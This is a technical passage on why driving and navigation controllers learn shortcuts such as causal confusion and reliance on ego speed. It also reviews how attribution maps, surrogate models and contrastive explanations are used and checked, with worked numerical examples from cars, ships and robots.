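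A test on recorded data cannot reveal this. In such an open-loop test, the controller proposes a trajectory and a program compares it with the one the human drove, but the next image still shows the road from the human's position. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the controller's actions determine the next image.

The NAVSIM v2 benchmark is a compromise between the two. According to *RAP* (2025), it starts from recorded drives and generates artificial camera views from places the car would have reached if it had departed from the recording. For training, in a procedure called DAgger, the expert specifies what to do in situations that the learner's own actions have led to. This supplies the missing examples, but it requires the expert to be available and would be dangerous on a public road.

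### Causal confusion

A controller can also learn to act on something that merely accompanies the expert's action, an error called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A camera films the road and the dashboard, where braking turns on a lamp. Because braking lasts for many frames, a lit lamp is an excellent predictor that the driver will be braking in the next frame, and a network can fit the recordings by braking whenever the lamp is on. When the network drives, however, the lamp stays off until the network brakes, so a network that waits for the lamp never starts braking.

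This rule amounts to "repeat the last action". A recording of 1,000 frames might contain five braking episodes of 20 frames each, none at the very start or end. The rule would be wrong in the first frame of each episode, when the driver has just begun to brake, and in the first frame after it, when the driver has just stopped braking. That makes 10 errors and a score of 99%. A controller that responds to the road but gets 20 scattered frames wrong would score only 98%.

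In the recording, the rule is wrong for only one frame, because by the next frame the human driver has pressed the pedal and switched on the lamp. On the road, no one presses the pedal or switches on the lamp, so the controller misses all five episodes entirely.

Ten times as much driving of the same kind would leave the score at 99%. Doubling the frame rate would raise it to 99.5%, because the same 10 errors would be spread over 2,000 frames. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a controller component for which copying its input was the exact solution of the training problem, so no amount of data would have removed the shortcut. A more useful score would count only the 10 frames in which the driver's action changes, all of which "repeat the last action" gets wrong.

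Real controllers can go wrong in the same way without a dashboard lamp, because a car's past motion also reveals what the driver was just doing. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which two networks learned to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, identical except that only one received the car's recent path. That network predicted held-out human driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove worse, averaging 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and needing 2.94 interventions against 1.30, though the results varied a good deal between runs.

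An experimenter could show that the brake lamp does not cause the human driver to brake by switching it on and off by hand and seeing that the driver's braking did not change. de Haan and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. They trained a single network to act on any subset of its inputs, then used a small number of trial runs or questions to the expert to find the subset that worked. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ candidate sets of causes. The method needs a list of separate candidate causes, which raw camera pixels do not provide.

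### Planners that score well without cameras

A controller can rely on the car's own speed just as it can on the brake lamp. Li, Yu and colleagues trained a small network whose only inputs were the ego status (the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle) and a command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, its average displacement error, the distance between the planned and the recorded positions, was 0.35 metres over three seconds. Two well-known camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, had errors of 0.46 and 0.37 metres when they also received the ego status. With cameras alone, their errors rose to 1.03 and 1.25 metres.

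The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives the same explanation as Li, Yu and colleagues: most of the recorded driving is on straight roads, where keeping the current velocity is nearly optimal.

Li, Yu and colleagues changed VAD's inputs one at a time to find out which it relied on. When they replaced the camera images with blank ones, VAD could no longer detect any objects, yet its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading while the cameras still worked raised the error to 3.19 metres. The blank-image result is the stronger evidence, because a false speed would cause errors in any planner that has to work out how far the car will travel in three seconds.

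The cameras made some difference. With blank images, VAD's collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and its planned trajectories hit the road edge in 3.71% of cases, up from 2.47%. The network without cameras also hit the road edge more often than UniAD, at 2.93% against 1.59%. Displacement error barely reflects such differences, so a low displacement error is weak evidence that a planner responds to what is on the road. These results come from research planners tested on one set of recordings and do not show that cars in service make no use of their cameras.

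### Auditing a planner with physics

If scores do not reveal what a planner relies on, an engineer can remove objects from the scene and see how the planner reacts. The engineer also needs a standard for deciding which reactions are unjustified, because a planner should react strongly to some objects, such as a car braking in front of it. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes that standard from physics. Its audit works on a finished planner without retraining it, as long as the planner represents each detected object separately.

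For each object, the audit deletes the object's representation, runs the planning stage again and measures how far the trajectory moves. Dividing by the largest movement in the frame gives an influence I between 0 and 1. The audit then calculates how plausible it is that the object could affect the car:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the detector's confidence, π measures how far the object or its predicted path overlaps the car's path, τ rises as a possible collision gets closer in time, and ω is a weight for the type of object, higher for pedestrians and cyclists. The suspicion score is I × (1 − ρ). It is set at zero for any object with ρ of at least 0.6, and the audit flags an object when the score exceeds 0.5. (An extra factor for influence that varies with weather or time of day played no part when the audit examined single frames.)

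Guo and colleagues first tried this on 400 artificial scenes, using a mock planner with two built-in shortcuts: it braked for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. The mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and a plausibility of 0.06, which gives a score of 0.84 × (1 − 0.06), or 0.79, well above the threshold. Vehicles in the car's path had almost as much influence, 0.76, but were not flagged because their plausibility was 0.78. Of the objects the audit flagged, 95% were real shortcuts, and it found 89% of all the shortcuts. A method that used only influence found slightly more, but only 34% of the objects it flagged were real shortcuts.

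Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a published planner, on 81 real frames from nuScenes. On average, relevant objects had about 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones. In a typical frame, though, the most influential irrelevant object changed the trajectory by 4.8%, about as much as an average relevant object (4.6%). This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it sets the most influential of some 40 irrelevant objects in each frame against an average for the relevant ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that SparseDrive does rely on irrelevant objects, but only in particular frames.

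Deleting the flagged objects made little difference to the usual scores. The displacement error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that this measure does not capture what a planner relies on. Their own stability measure improved only from 0.887 to 0.896, and they acknowledge that it overstates the benefit on real frames because it selects its test objects using the audit's plausibility score.

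The audit's physics also leaves out some risks that a good driver considers. A bus standing at the kerb may get a low plausibility score, even though a driver is right to slow down for it because a child may step out from behind it. The audit cannot examine anything that is not on the list of detected objects, such as a pedestrian the detector missed, a shadow on the road or the car's own speed, which is the best-documented shortcut.

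### Removing shortcuts during training

*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is meant to keep a planner from learning such shortcuts. It starts from the observation that the setting of a scene affects both what the planner sees and what the driver does. If most braking in the recordings happens at junctions, a planner may learn to slow down at junctions but react sluggishly to a braking car elsewhere.

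Statisticians correct for this with a formula called backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, z) · P(z)

S is what the planner sees, Y is the driver's action, and the sum runs over the settings z. The term do(S) means that someone sets S instead of observing it. Suppose that when the car in front slows, drivers brake 90% of the time at junctions and 60% of the time elsewhere. If 80% of slowing cars are at junctions, the recordings show braking in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of cases. If junctions make up 20% of all driving, the adjusted figure is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. The 18-point difference comes from where the slowing cars were.

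Recorded scenes lack a complete list of settings, so Tang and colleagues build a substitute. They run a trained VAD model over all the training data, collect its internal representations of objects, map elements and the movements of other road users, and group similar ones into 10, 3 and 6 clusters respectively. They then train a new model from scratch, with modules added at several points. These modules estimate which part of a representation could have been predicted from the clusters and subtract a learned amount of that part.

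On nuScenes, this reduced the displacement error of a small version of VAD from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and its collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. The displacement error in turns fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. The model also did better in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator with a safety-critical event on every route, but it still completed only 19.42% of routes successfully, up from 14.18%.

The evidence that the new model relies less on speed is mixed. When Tang and colleagues set the speed reading to zero, the new model's error rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres and the original's rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres, both about ninefold increases. With an absurd reading of 100 metres per second, the new model's error was 6.01 metres and the original's was 18.31 metres. The new model therefore copes better with a wildly wrong speed, but a missing speed still multiplies its error by almost as much as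 it did the original's.

Tang and colleagues call their method an approximation of backdoor adjustment and do not claim to have proved that it isolates true causes. Guo and colleagues object more fundamentally that such methods look for misleading associations within the features the model has learned. If mailboxes and braking appear together in every recording, the recordings contain no evidence that the association is false. The clusters also have no names, so an engineer cannot tell from them which associations the training removed.

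Other researchers diagnose the problem differently. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, blame noise in the human trajectories, such as small deviations due to driving style, and train their planner mainly to follow the lane centrelines that its perception stage detects. It succeeded on 48.64% of Bench2Drive routes. This result is not directly comparable with that of *CausalVAD*, which had trained only on real recordings from nuScenes. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked during 71 minutes of simulated driving and trained a network to produce high activations for those parts of the image. This helps only to the extent that drivers look at what they are reacting to.

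Each of these methods targets a particular source of confusion, and according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, nobody has shown that a method that fixes one source also fixes another. An engineer who has stopped a planner from relying on its speed still has to check whether it brakes for mailboxes. Planners that write out their reasons need the same checks.

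## Attribution maps and surrogate models: which inputs mattered

After a car brakes, an engineer can estimate how much each input contributed to the decision. The result, called an attribution, is a list of numbers, one for each input. For a camera image, software usually displays the numbers as a coloured overlay called a saliency map. Engineers can also fit a much simpler model, called a surrogate, to the controller's outputs and use it to explain the controller's decisions. Attributions and surrogates are both post-hoc explanations, which means that engineers compute them for a finished model. Because they play no part in the model's decisions, they can be wrong even when the controller works perfectly.

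### Removing one input at a time

In an occlusion test, the engineer covers part of the image with a grey patch, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. The engineer then moves the patch and repeats the test. The physics-based audit that revealed a planner braking for mailboxes used the same idea, but deleted whole objects.

Suppose a planner's braking strength, from 0 to 1, depends on two cues:

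| Scene | Braking strength |
|---|---|
| Neither cue | 0 |
| Wet road only | 0.2 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.6 |
| Pedestrian and wet road | 1.0 |

In the scene with both cues, removing the pedestrian lowers the braking by 0.8 and removing the wet road lowers it by 0.4. These reductions add up to 1.2, more than the car's total braking of 1.0. With both cues present, the planner brakes 0.2 harder than the sum of its braking for each cue alone, and adding the two reductions counts that 0.2 twice because each one includes it.

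Removing inputs one at a time can also understate their importance. If a red light and a stationary car ahead would each be enough to make a car stop, removing only one of them does not change the decision, so both score zero.

The grey patch is itself a problem, since the output may change simply because the network has never seen such an image, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

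### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the double counting. The engineer adds the cues one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each cue with the average change it makes. If the pedestrian comes first, it adds 0.6 and the wet road then adds 0.4. If the wet road comes first, it adds 0.2 and the pedestrian then adds 0.8. The pedestrian's credit is (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7 and the road's is (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3, which add up to 1.0.

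For n inputs, the credit of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) unified several explanation methods under this scheme, which they called SHAP. They proved that only one solution in a broad class of attributions has a particular set of desirable properties.

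The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of inputs. Two cues make four scenes, but 20 make more than a million. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for an image of 100 × 100 pixels, even a single ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network. Software therefore uses approximations, and according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the original ones assume that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. A vehicle's inputs are rarely independent, so a program that varies them separately may test the network on a car whose speedometer reads 14 metres per second while its wheel sensors read zero.

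### Gradients

Gradient methods are much faster. The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Computing the gradient for every pixel takes about as much work as one training step, because training uses the same calculation on the weights instead of the inputs.

A plain gradient can miss an obvious cause. Suppose x measures the evidence for a pedestrian and the braking strength is 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Braking rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. When x is 2, the car is braking fully because of the pedestrian, but a slight change in x doesn't change the braking, so the gradient is zero and the map attributes none of the braking to the pedestrian.

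Sundararajan and colleagues solved this with integrated gradients. Their method compares the actual input x with a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of any cue, and averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. The credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is all of the braking. The credits always add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to estimate the average.

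Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. Suppose a planner drives at the lower of two speed limits, 10 metres per second for a bend and 30 from a road sign, and the baseline for both is 0. Integrated gradients attribute all of the planned speed to the bend. Shapley values attribute 5 each to the bend and the sign, because the planned speed stays at 0 until both limits are raised from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give the same example in abstract form, admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". An engineer who wants to know which limit determined the car's speed would prefer integrated gradients.

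Grad-CAM, a method introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), works on the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer produces a set of feature maps, which are grids of activations, one for each filter. The method averages the gradient over each map to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

The grids have far fewer cells than the image has pixels, so the result is a blurry patch rather than an outline of an object.

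### How the baseline changes the answer

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by an average gradient, so black pixels always receive zero attribution. A pedestrian's black coat therefore receives none, even if it strongly affected the network's output. With a white baseline, the coat can receive attribution, but the same problem occurs for a white van.

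The braking example has the same difficulty. With a dry, empty road as the baseline, the attribution is 0.7 for the pedestrian and 0.3 for the wet road. An engineer in a rainy city might reasonably use a wet, empty road instead. The pedestrian then accounts for the entire rise in braking from 0.2 to 1.0. Both attributions are correct for their baselines, but a heatmap rarely specifies which baseline it uses.

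Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero. That suits a network that identifies objects, since a score of zero means it has found nothing. But for a steering network, an output of zero is also a decision, to drive straight ahead.

### What PilotNet looked at

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple saliency method that NVIDIA's engineers developed for PilotNet, their early camera-based steering network, and ran on the computer in the test car. The program averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer. It then enlarges the last layer's average to the size of the layer before it, multiplies the two, and repeats the process layer by layer back to the image. A region is highlighted only if it produced strong activations at every level.

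The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of parked cars and, on a road without markings, the grass at the roadside. They did not highlight a line from a pedestrian crossing. In one drive, they highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle. To the engineers' knowledge, that kind of vehicle had never appeared in the training data.

Such pictures are persuasive, but the calculation uses only the convolutional layers, not the three later layers that turn their features into a steering command. If those three layers had random weights, the car would steer at random, but the map would be the same.

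Bojarski and colleagues therefore tested the maps by altering the images. They widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels and shifted them sideways while the rest of the image stayed in place. Across 200 images, the median steering command changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together controlled the steering. It does not distinguish the effect of the lane marking from that of the parked car beside it, because both moved at once. The result comes from a network that produced steering commands, whereas the version in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) produces a trajectory.

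### Maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used random weights as a general test of saliency methods. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining what the network has learned. In a second test, they compared saliency maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which had memorised its training examples but could only guess on new images.

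Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained network, and it produced very similar pictures.

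After several rounds of randomisation, the integrated-gradients map still showed the bird in the picture, although the positive and negative credits were scrambled and their rank correlation with the original map had dropped to zero. The formula multiplies each gradient by the input, so the outline of the bird shows through whatever the gradients are. An engineer who judged the map by eye would have accepted it as an explanation of a network that no longer contained what it had learned.

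Later work has qualified the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that don't modify the gradients react to randomised weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to object detectors, which are closer to what a vehicle uses.

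A failure is therefore a reason to doubt the method on that particular task. Passing the test is weaker evidence than researchers sometimes suggest, because a correct map displayed upside down would also change with the weights, and so would pass while highlighting the wrong regions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nevertheless concludes from a successful test that its highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

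Checking an explanation directly would require a known correct one to compare it with, and none exists for real networks. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They point out that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same decision. They also note that inspecting a map by eye cannot show whether an odd result comes from the network or from the map. If the map for a braking decision highlights the sky, the network may have reacted to the sky, or the map may be wrong.

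### A correct map and a wrong turn

Even a faithful attribution map shows only where the important pixels are, not what the network represented them as or why they led to one action rather than another.

In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (2026), for example, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues trained a driving network on dashboard-camera images that people had labelled with suitable actions and reasons. The network chooses among four actions, such as "turn left", and 21 reasons, such as "obstacles on the left lane". In one rainy scene, the Grad-CAM map highlighted an obstacle on the left and the network gave the correct reason, but it still chose to turn left.

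Hosseini Azad and colleagues interpret this as the network attending to the right object but choosing the wrong action. However, they computed each map from the scores for the action and the reason together, with equal weight, so the highlight may have come entirely from the reason, and the obstacle may have had no influence on the turn. Separate maps for the action and the reason would help to settle this, as would erasing the obstacle from the image.

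The part of the network that selects reasons receives the probabilities of the four actions as an input. This makes the reasons more consistent with the decision, but it also means the network computes the action first, so the stated reason cannot have caused it.

The evaluation used the F1 score, which penalises both missed labels and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect match. On 4,548 test images, the model scored 0.551 for its reasons, the highest of the nine models compared. It scored 0.710 for its actions, below the best score of 0.734. Its joint score, which counts only correct actions paired with correct reasons, was 0.487, compared with 0.462 for an earlier model. When the researchers trained the reason stage with the correct actions as input, its score rose to 0.607.

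All of these scores measure agreement with the reasons people chose as sensible when they looked at the pictures, so the scores test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The averages also hide low scores on rare cases. The score for the reason "obstacle: rider", which covers cyclists and applies to only 233 images in the dataset, was 0.114, compared with 0.509 for pedestrians, with 1,539 images.

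### Attention maps and a ship that avoids collisions

Many networks contain an attention mechanism, which combines information from several sources in a weighted average. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and change with every input. An attention map shows how much of each source went into the average, but not what the information was or whether later layers used it. The weights are therefore an incomplete explanation, even though the network does use them.

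Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, found this problem in a simulated ship. They used reinforcement learning to train a controller that steers towards a waypoint among up to six other ships. In one encounter, after the danger had passed, the controller gave nearly all its attention weight to an overtaking ship that posed little risk. The weights have to add up to 1, so some ship always gets a large share. When only one other ship is in view, it gets a weight of 1 even if it is far away and heading in the opposite direction.

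Yoshioka and Hashimoto's solution was to multiply each ship's attention weight by its danger. The training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses the rudder angle and a critic that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. They split the critic to produce a separate value for each of the other ships, where a low value means danger. For example, a harmless ship with an attention weight of 0.95 and a danger of 0.02 would score 0.019, while a ship on a collision course with a weight of 0.4 and a danger of 0.5 would score 0.2. In the encounter with the overtaking ship, the product correctly marked one of the harmless ships as irrelevant.

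Yoshioka and Hashimoto tried a second measure, which is how much the critic's values improve when the ship takes the chosen rudder angle instead of going straight. The two measures followed a similar trend about 600 seconds into the encounter but differed between 200 and 500 seconds. They leave the comparison to future work with experts. Experienced seafarers could judge which explanation is more plausible, but not which is faithful to how the network chose the rudder angle.

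The danger half of the product is open to doubt because the actor steers without the critic once training is over. The critic's danger values describe what the actor was trained to avoid, which may differ from what the actor responds to.

Deleting one ship at a time from the actor's input and checking whether the rudder angle changes would be a more direct test. With six ships, this would require only six extra runs of a small network every five seconds. Yoshioka and Hashimoto consider methods that modify the input too computationally demanding to run in real time, which is true when the input is a camera image with thousands of pixels.

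### Fitting a simple model near one situation

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a surrogate to a network's behaviour around one input. For an image, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proceed as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and run the network on them.
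3. Give copies that are closer to the original a higher weight.
4. Fit a linear formula g with a limited number of patches, choosing its coefficients to minimise Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

Here f(z) is the network's output for copy z and π(z) is that copy's weight. The coefficients are the explanation.

In the braking example, if all four scenes have equal weight, the best linear formula is

braking = −0.05 + 0.7 × pedestrian + 0.3 × wet road

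where each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The coefficients match the Shapley values. The formula is off by 0.05 in every scene, because it has no term for the combination of the two cues.

A common measure of agreement is R², which is 1 minus the squared error of the surrogate divided by the squared error of always predicting the average. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the surrogate is no better than the average. Here it is 1 − 0.01/0.59, or about 0.98.

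The coefficients depend on the weighting. If a scene with one cue removed counts a quarter as much as the original, and the scene with both removed a sixteenth, the coefficients become 0.76 and 0.36. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, they approach 0.8 and 0.4, the results of the occlusion test. An engineer who reports LIME coefficients therefore also has to report the size of the neighbourhood.

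LIME has other sources of error. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that randomly sampling the copies adds uncertainty to the explanation. Patches also can't account for some behaviour, such as a planner slowing down because the whole image looks hazy, which doesn't depend on any one patch. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the network is far from linear even close to the input, though a poor fit on the sampled copies would reveal this. LIME was also slow in 2016, taking about 10 minutes to explain one decision of a large image network.

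### Decision trees for a docking ship

A surrogate can also cover a controller's whole range of situations. A linear model tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the berth is less than 50 metres away, and each series of results leads to a "leaf" with its own linear formula. The neural network still steers, while the tree runs alongside it to provide explanations.

*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) built a linear model tree for a controller that docks a vessel in a simulated version of Trondheim harbour. The controller receives nine numbers describing the vessel's position, heading, motion and nearest obstacle, and sets the force and angle of two thrusters and the force of a third. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues,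 2022) then improved the method by making the tree test its inputs in a fixed order, with position and heading first, then obstacles, then speed.

| Tree | Leaves | Mean error, as % of each output's range |
|---|---|---|
| First tree | 681 | 7.6–9.3 |
| Later tree, no fixed order | 467 | 3.8–7.8 |
| Fixed order, small | 100 | 1.8–2.7 |
| Fixed order, large | 312 | 1.3–2.2 |

Small errors in a tree's individual outputs can add up and put the vessel on a different path. The vessel hit an obstacle about 3% more often when steered by the first tree than by the neural network. In one approach close to the harbour boundary, the network docked successfully but all three later trees failed.

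The first tree also differed most from the network in runs where the network crashed, the runs an accident investigator would most want to understand. The researchers suggest making use of this by alerting a supervisor whenever the tree and the network disagree.

The explanations have weaknesses that the error figures do not capture. An input's importance is its coefficient in the current leaf multiplied by its value, as a share of the total for all inputs, so the questions that led to the leaf do not count. Suppose the tree sends every case with an obstacle closer than 5 metres to a leaf whose formula is "full reverse". The obstacle would then have an importance of zero, even though it is the whole reason for the manoeuvre.

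Multiplying by the input's value can also hide the influence of an input whose value is near zero. Once the vessel reached the berth, the first tree assigned most of the importance to the nearest obstacle and little to the distance from the berth. Gjærum and colleagues consider this correct because the obstacle readings were changing and the distance was not. But the distance is close to zero at the berth, so the tree would assign it little importance even if the network were using it to hold the vessel in place.

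None of the trees is small enough for a person to understand as a whole. Gjærum and colleagues designed a display for seafarers that reduces the inputs to four: distance to the berth, speed, obstacle and heading. They had not yet tested it with seafarers.

### Fuzzy rules for a mobile robot

The explanation can change abruptly when a situation crosses from one leaf of a tree to another. Fuzzy rules make the transition gradual because a situation can satisfy several rules to different degrees. For example, one rule might be "if the obstacle is near, turn with strength 0.8" and another "if it is far, turn with strength 0.1". If an obstacle counts as 75% near and 25% far, the turn strength is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625.

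Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, fitted rules of this kind to a neural network that steers a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot, around three obstacles. They compared them with LIME and SHAP in 100 small regions on each of four maps:

| Method | R² of the surrogate | Correlation of importance with effect |
|---|---|---|
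| Fuzzy rules | 0.74–0.80 | 0.61–0.67 |
| SHAP | not applicable | 0.54–0.59 |
| LIME | 0.24–0.29 | 0.45–0.52 |

The ranges cover the averages for the four maps. The clearest result is LIME's low R². Its linear formulas reproduced only about a quarter of the variation in the robot's turning, so their coefficients are weak evidence about the network. The fuzzy rules' advantage over SHAP is smaller, only 0.02 on one map. The second column shows the correlation between each input's stated importance and its estimated effect on the output. A correlation of 0.67 still leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

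The rules also explain only part of the robot's behaviour. Yin and colleagues reduced the network's 14 inputs to five quantities, including the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle. If the robot turned because of the second-nearest obstacle, no rule could show that. They explained only the size of the difference between the two wheel speeds, which shows how sharply the robot turns but not in which direction.

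Another of their experiments bears on how to measure agreement. They fitted fuzzy rules to a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, and compared both the forces it applied and the resulting motion of the pole:

| How they fitted the rules | Error in force | Error in the pole's angle over time |
|---|---|---|
| To all situations | 102.7 | 0.0228 |
| To the neighbourhood of the starting point | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
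| To the neighbourhood, then also to all situations | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| As above, then also to the pole's motion | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

Concentrating on the neighbourhood cut the error in force to a twentieth, but the pole's motion was no closer to the original, because the pole soon left the neighbourhood and the rules were inaccurate outside it. The third set of rules matched the forces slightly less well than the second but matched the motion far better. An R² calculated near one situation would therefore not show whether a surrogate behaves like the controller a few seconds later.

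### The same outputs for different reasons

A surrogate can match a controller on every available example and still identify the wrong input as the cause. On the earlier recordings in which every cyclist was passing a parked van, a surrogate that brakes for vans would match a planner that brakes for cyclists with an R² of 1, but it would wrongly attribute the braking to the van.

LIME and SHAP can separate the two by removing the cyclist and keeping the van. But an image with a grey patch where the cyclist was may be unlike anything in the planner's training data, and the planner may respond to it differently than to an empty road. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas note that earlier research found that people can design a model to hide a bias from such methods. Realistic images of the street with only the van, or only the cyclist, would give a fairer comparison, and an engineer with a good simulator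 can produce them.

The other way to rule out a mismatch is to control the vessel with the surrogate itself. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues point out that if a tree docked the vessel well enough to replace the neural network, its explanations would be guaranteed to be correct, since the tree would be selecting the actions, but their trees did not dock well enough to replace the network.

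## Contrastive and causal explanations: why this manoeuvre and not another

An officer who sees a ship begin a turn to starboard is more likely to ask why it is turning to starboard and not to port than to want a list of every input that mattered. A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why A and not B?" by naming the difference between the two options that decided the choice. Researchers call A the fact and B the foil. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the scene, normally the smallest one, that would have changed the decision. For example, "the car would have stopped if the light had been red" explains why the car drove on.

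Accident investigators also ask which objects caused an event. A set of objects is sufficient if the event still happens when those objects are the only ones in the scene. A set is necessary if removing it prevents the event. In both cases the set must be minimal, so every object in it makes a difference.

### One near miss, several answers

Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow street with only 40 cm to spare. A lorry is coming the other way with a bus close behind it, and either one alone would have kept the car from moving further out. An engineer who replays the scene in a simulator might get these answers:

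| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why pass so close instead of moving further out? | Moving out would have led to a collision with oncoming traffic |
| Why pass so close instead of waiting behind the cyclist? | The planner's penalty for the delay was larger than its penalty for the narrow gap |
| What small change would have made the car wait? | The cyclist riding 20 cm further from the kerb |
| Which objects were sufficient for the near miss? | The cyclist and the lorry, or the cyclist and the bus |
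| Which objects were necessary for it? | The cyclist, or the lorry and the bus together |

All five answers are correct. The first two differ because they use different foils. The comparison with waiting is more useful to a developer because it points to a badly chosen penalty.

The lorry belongs to a sufficient set, but removing it alone changes nothing because the bus still blocks the way. The "but-for" test (would this have happened but for the lorry?) therefore identifies neither vehicle as a cause, just as an occlusion test scores two cues at zero when either alone would have been enough. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, illustrate the problem with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest when one match would have started the fire.

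### How a ship planner compares two routes

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) recommends that automated ships show their remote operators each decision with the reasons for it and the alternatives. For *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built such a display for officers who supervise a collision-avoidance system. The system proposes a manoeuvre, and the officer either approves it or takes control.

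The planner creates candidate routes by adding a fixed change of course and a fixed change of speed to the autopilot's settings. It simulates each candidate and adds up seven costs:

- the risk of collision with other vessels;
- breaches of the international collision regulations, known as COLREGs;
- a related "transition" cost;
- deviation from the autopilot's speed;
- deviation from the autopilot's course;
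- change from the previous speed;
- change from the previous course.

The candidate with the lowest total wins. The ship follows it for five seconds, and then the planner repeats the calculation.

The explanation software works in four steps:

1. It runs the planner ahead of time in simulation until the first moment at which the ship would leave its original route. The officer can then read the explanation before the manoeuvre starts.
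2. It selects two foils. One is the original route. The other has a particular characteristic, such as a turn to port or a lower speed, and is the cheapest candidate that has it. (In the study, the researchers picked the characteristic by hand for each encounter.)
3. For each foil, it compares the costs one by one and selects the cost on which the proposed route gains most.
4. It converts that cost into something a navigator knows, such as the closest distance at which two vessels will pass or the number of a rule, and inserts it into a ready-made sentence.

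Suppose another vessel approaches head-on, the planner proposes a turn to starboard, and the foil is a turn to port. If the costs not shown are equal, the comparison might look like this:

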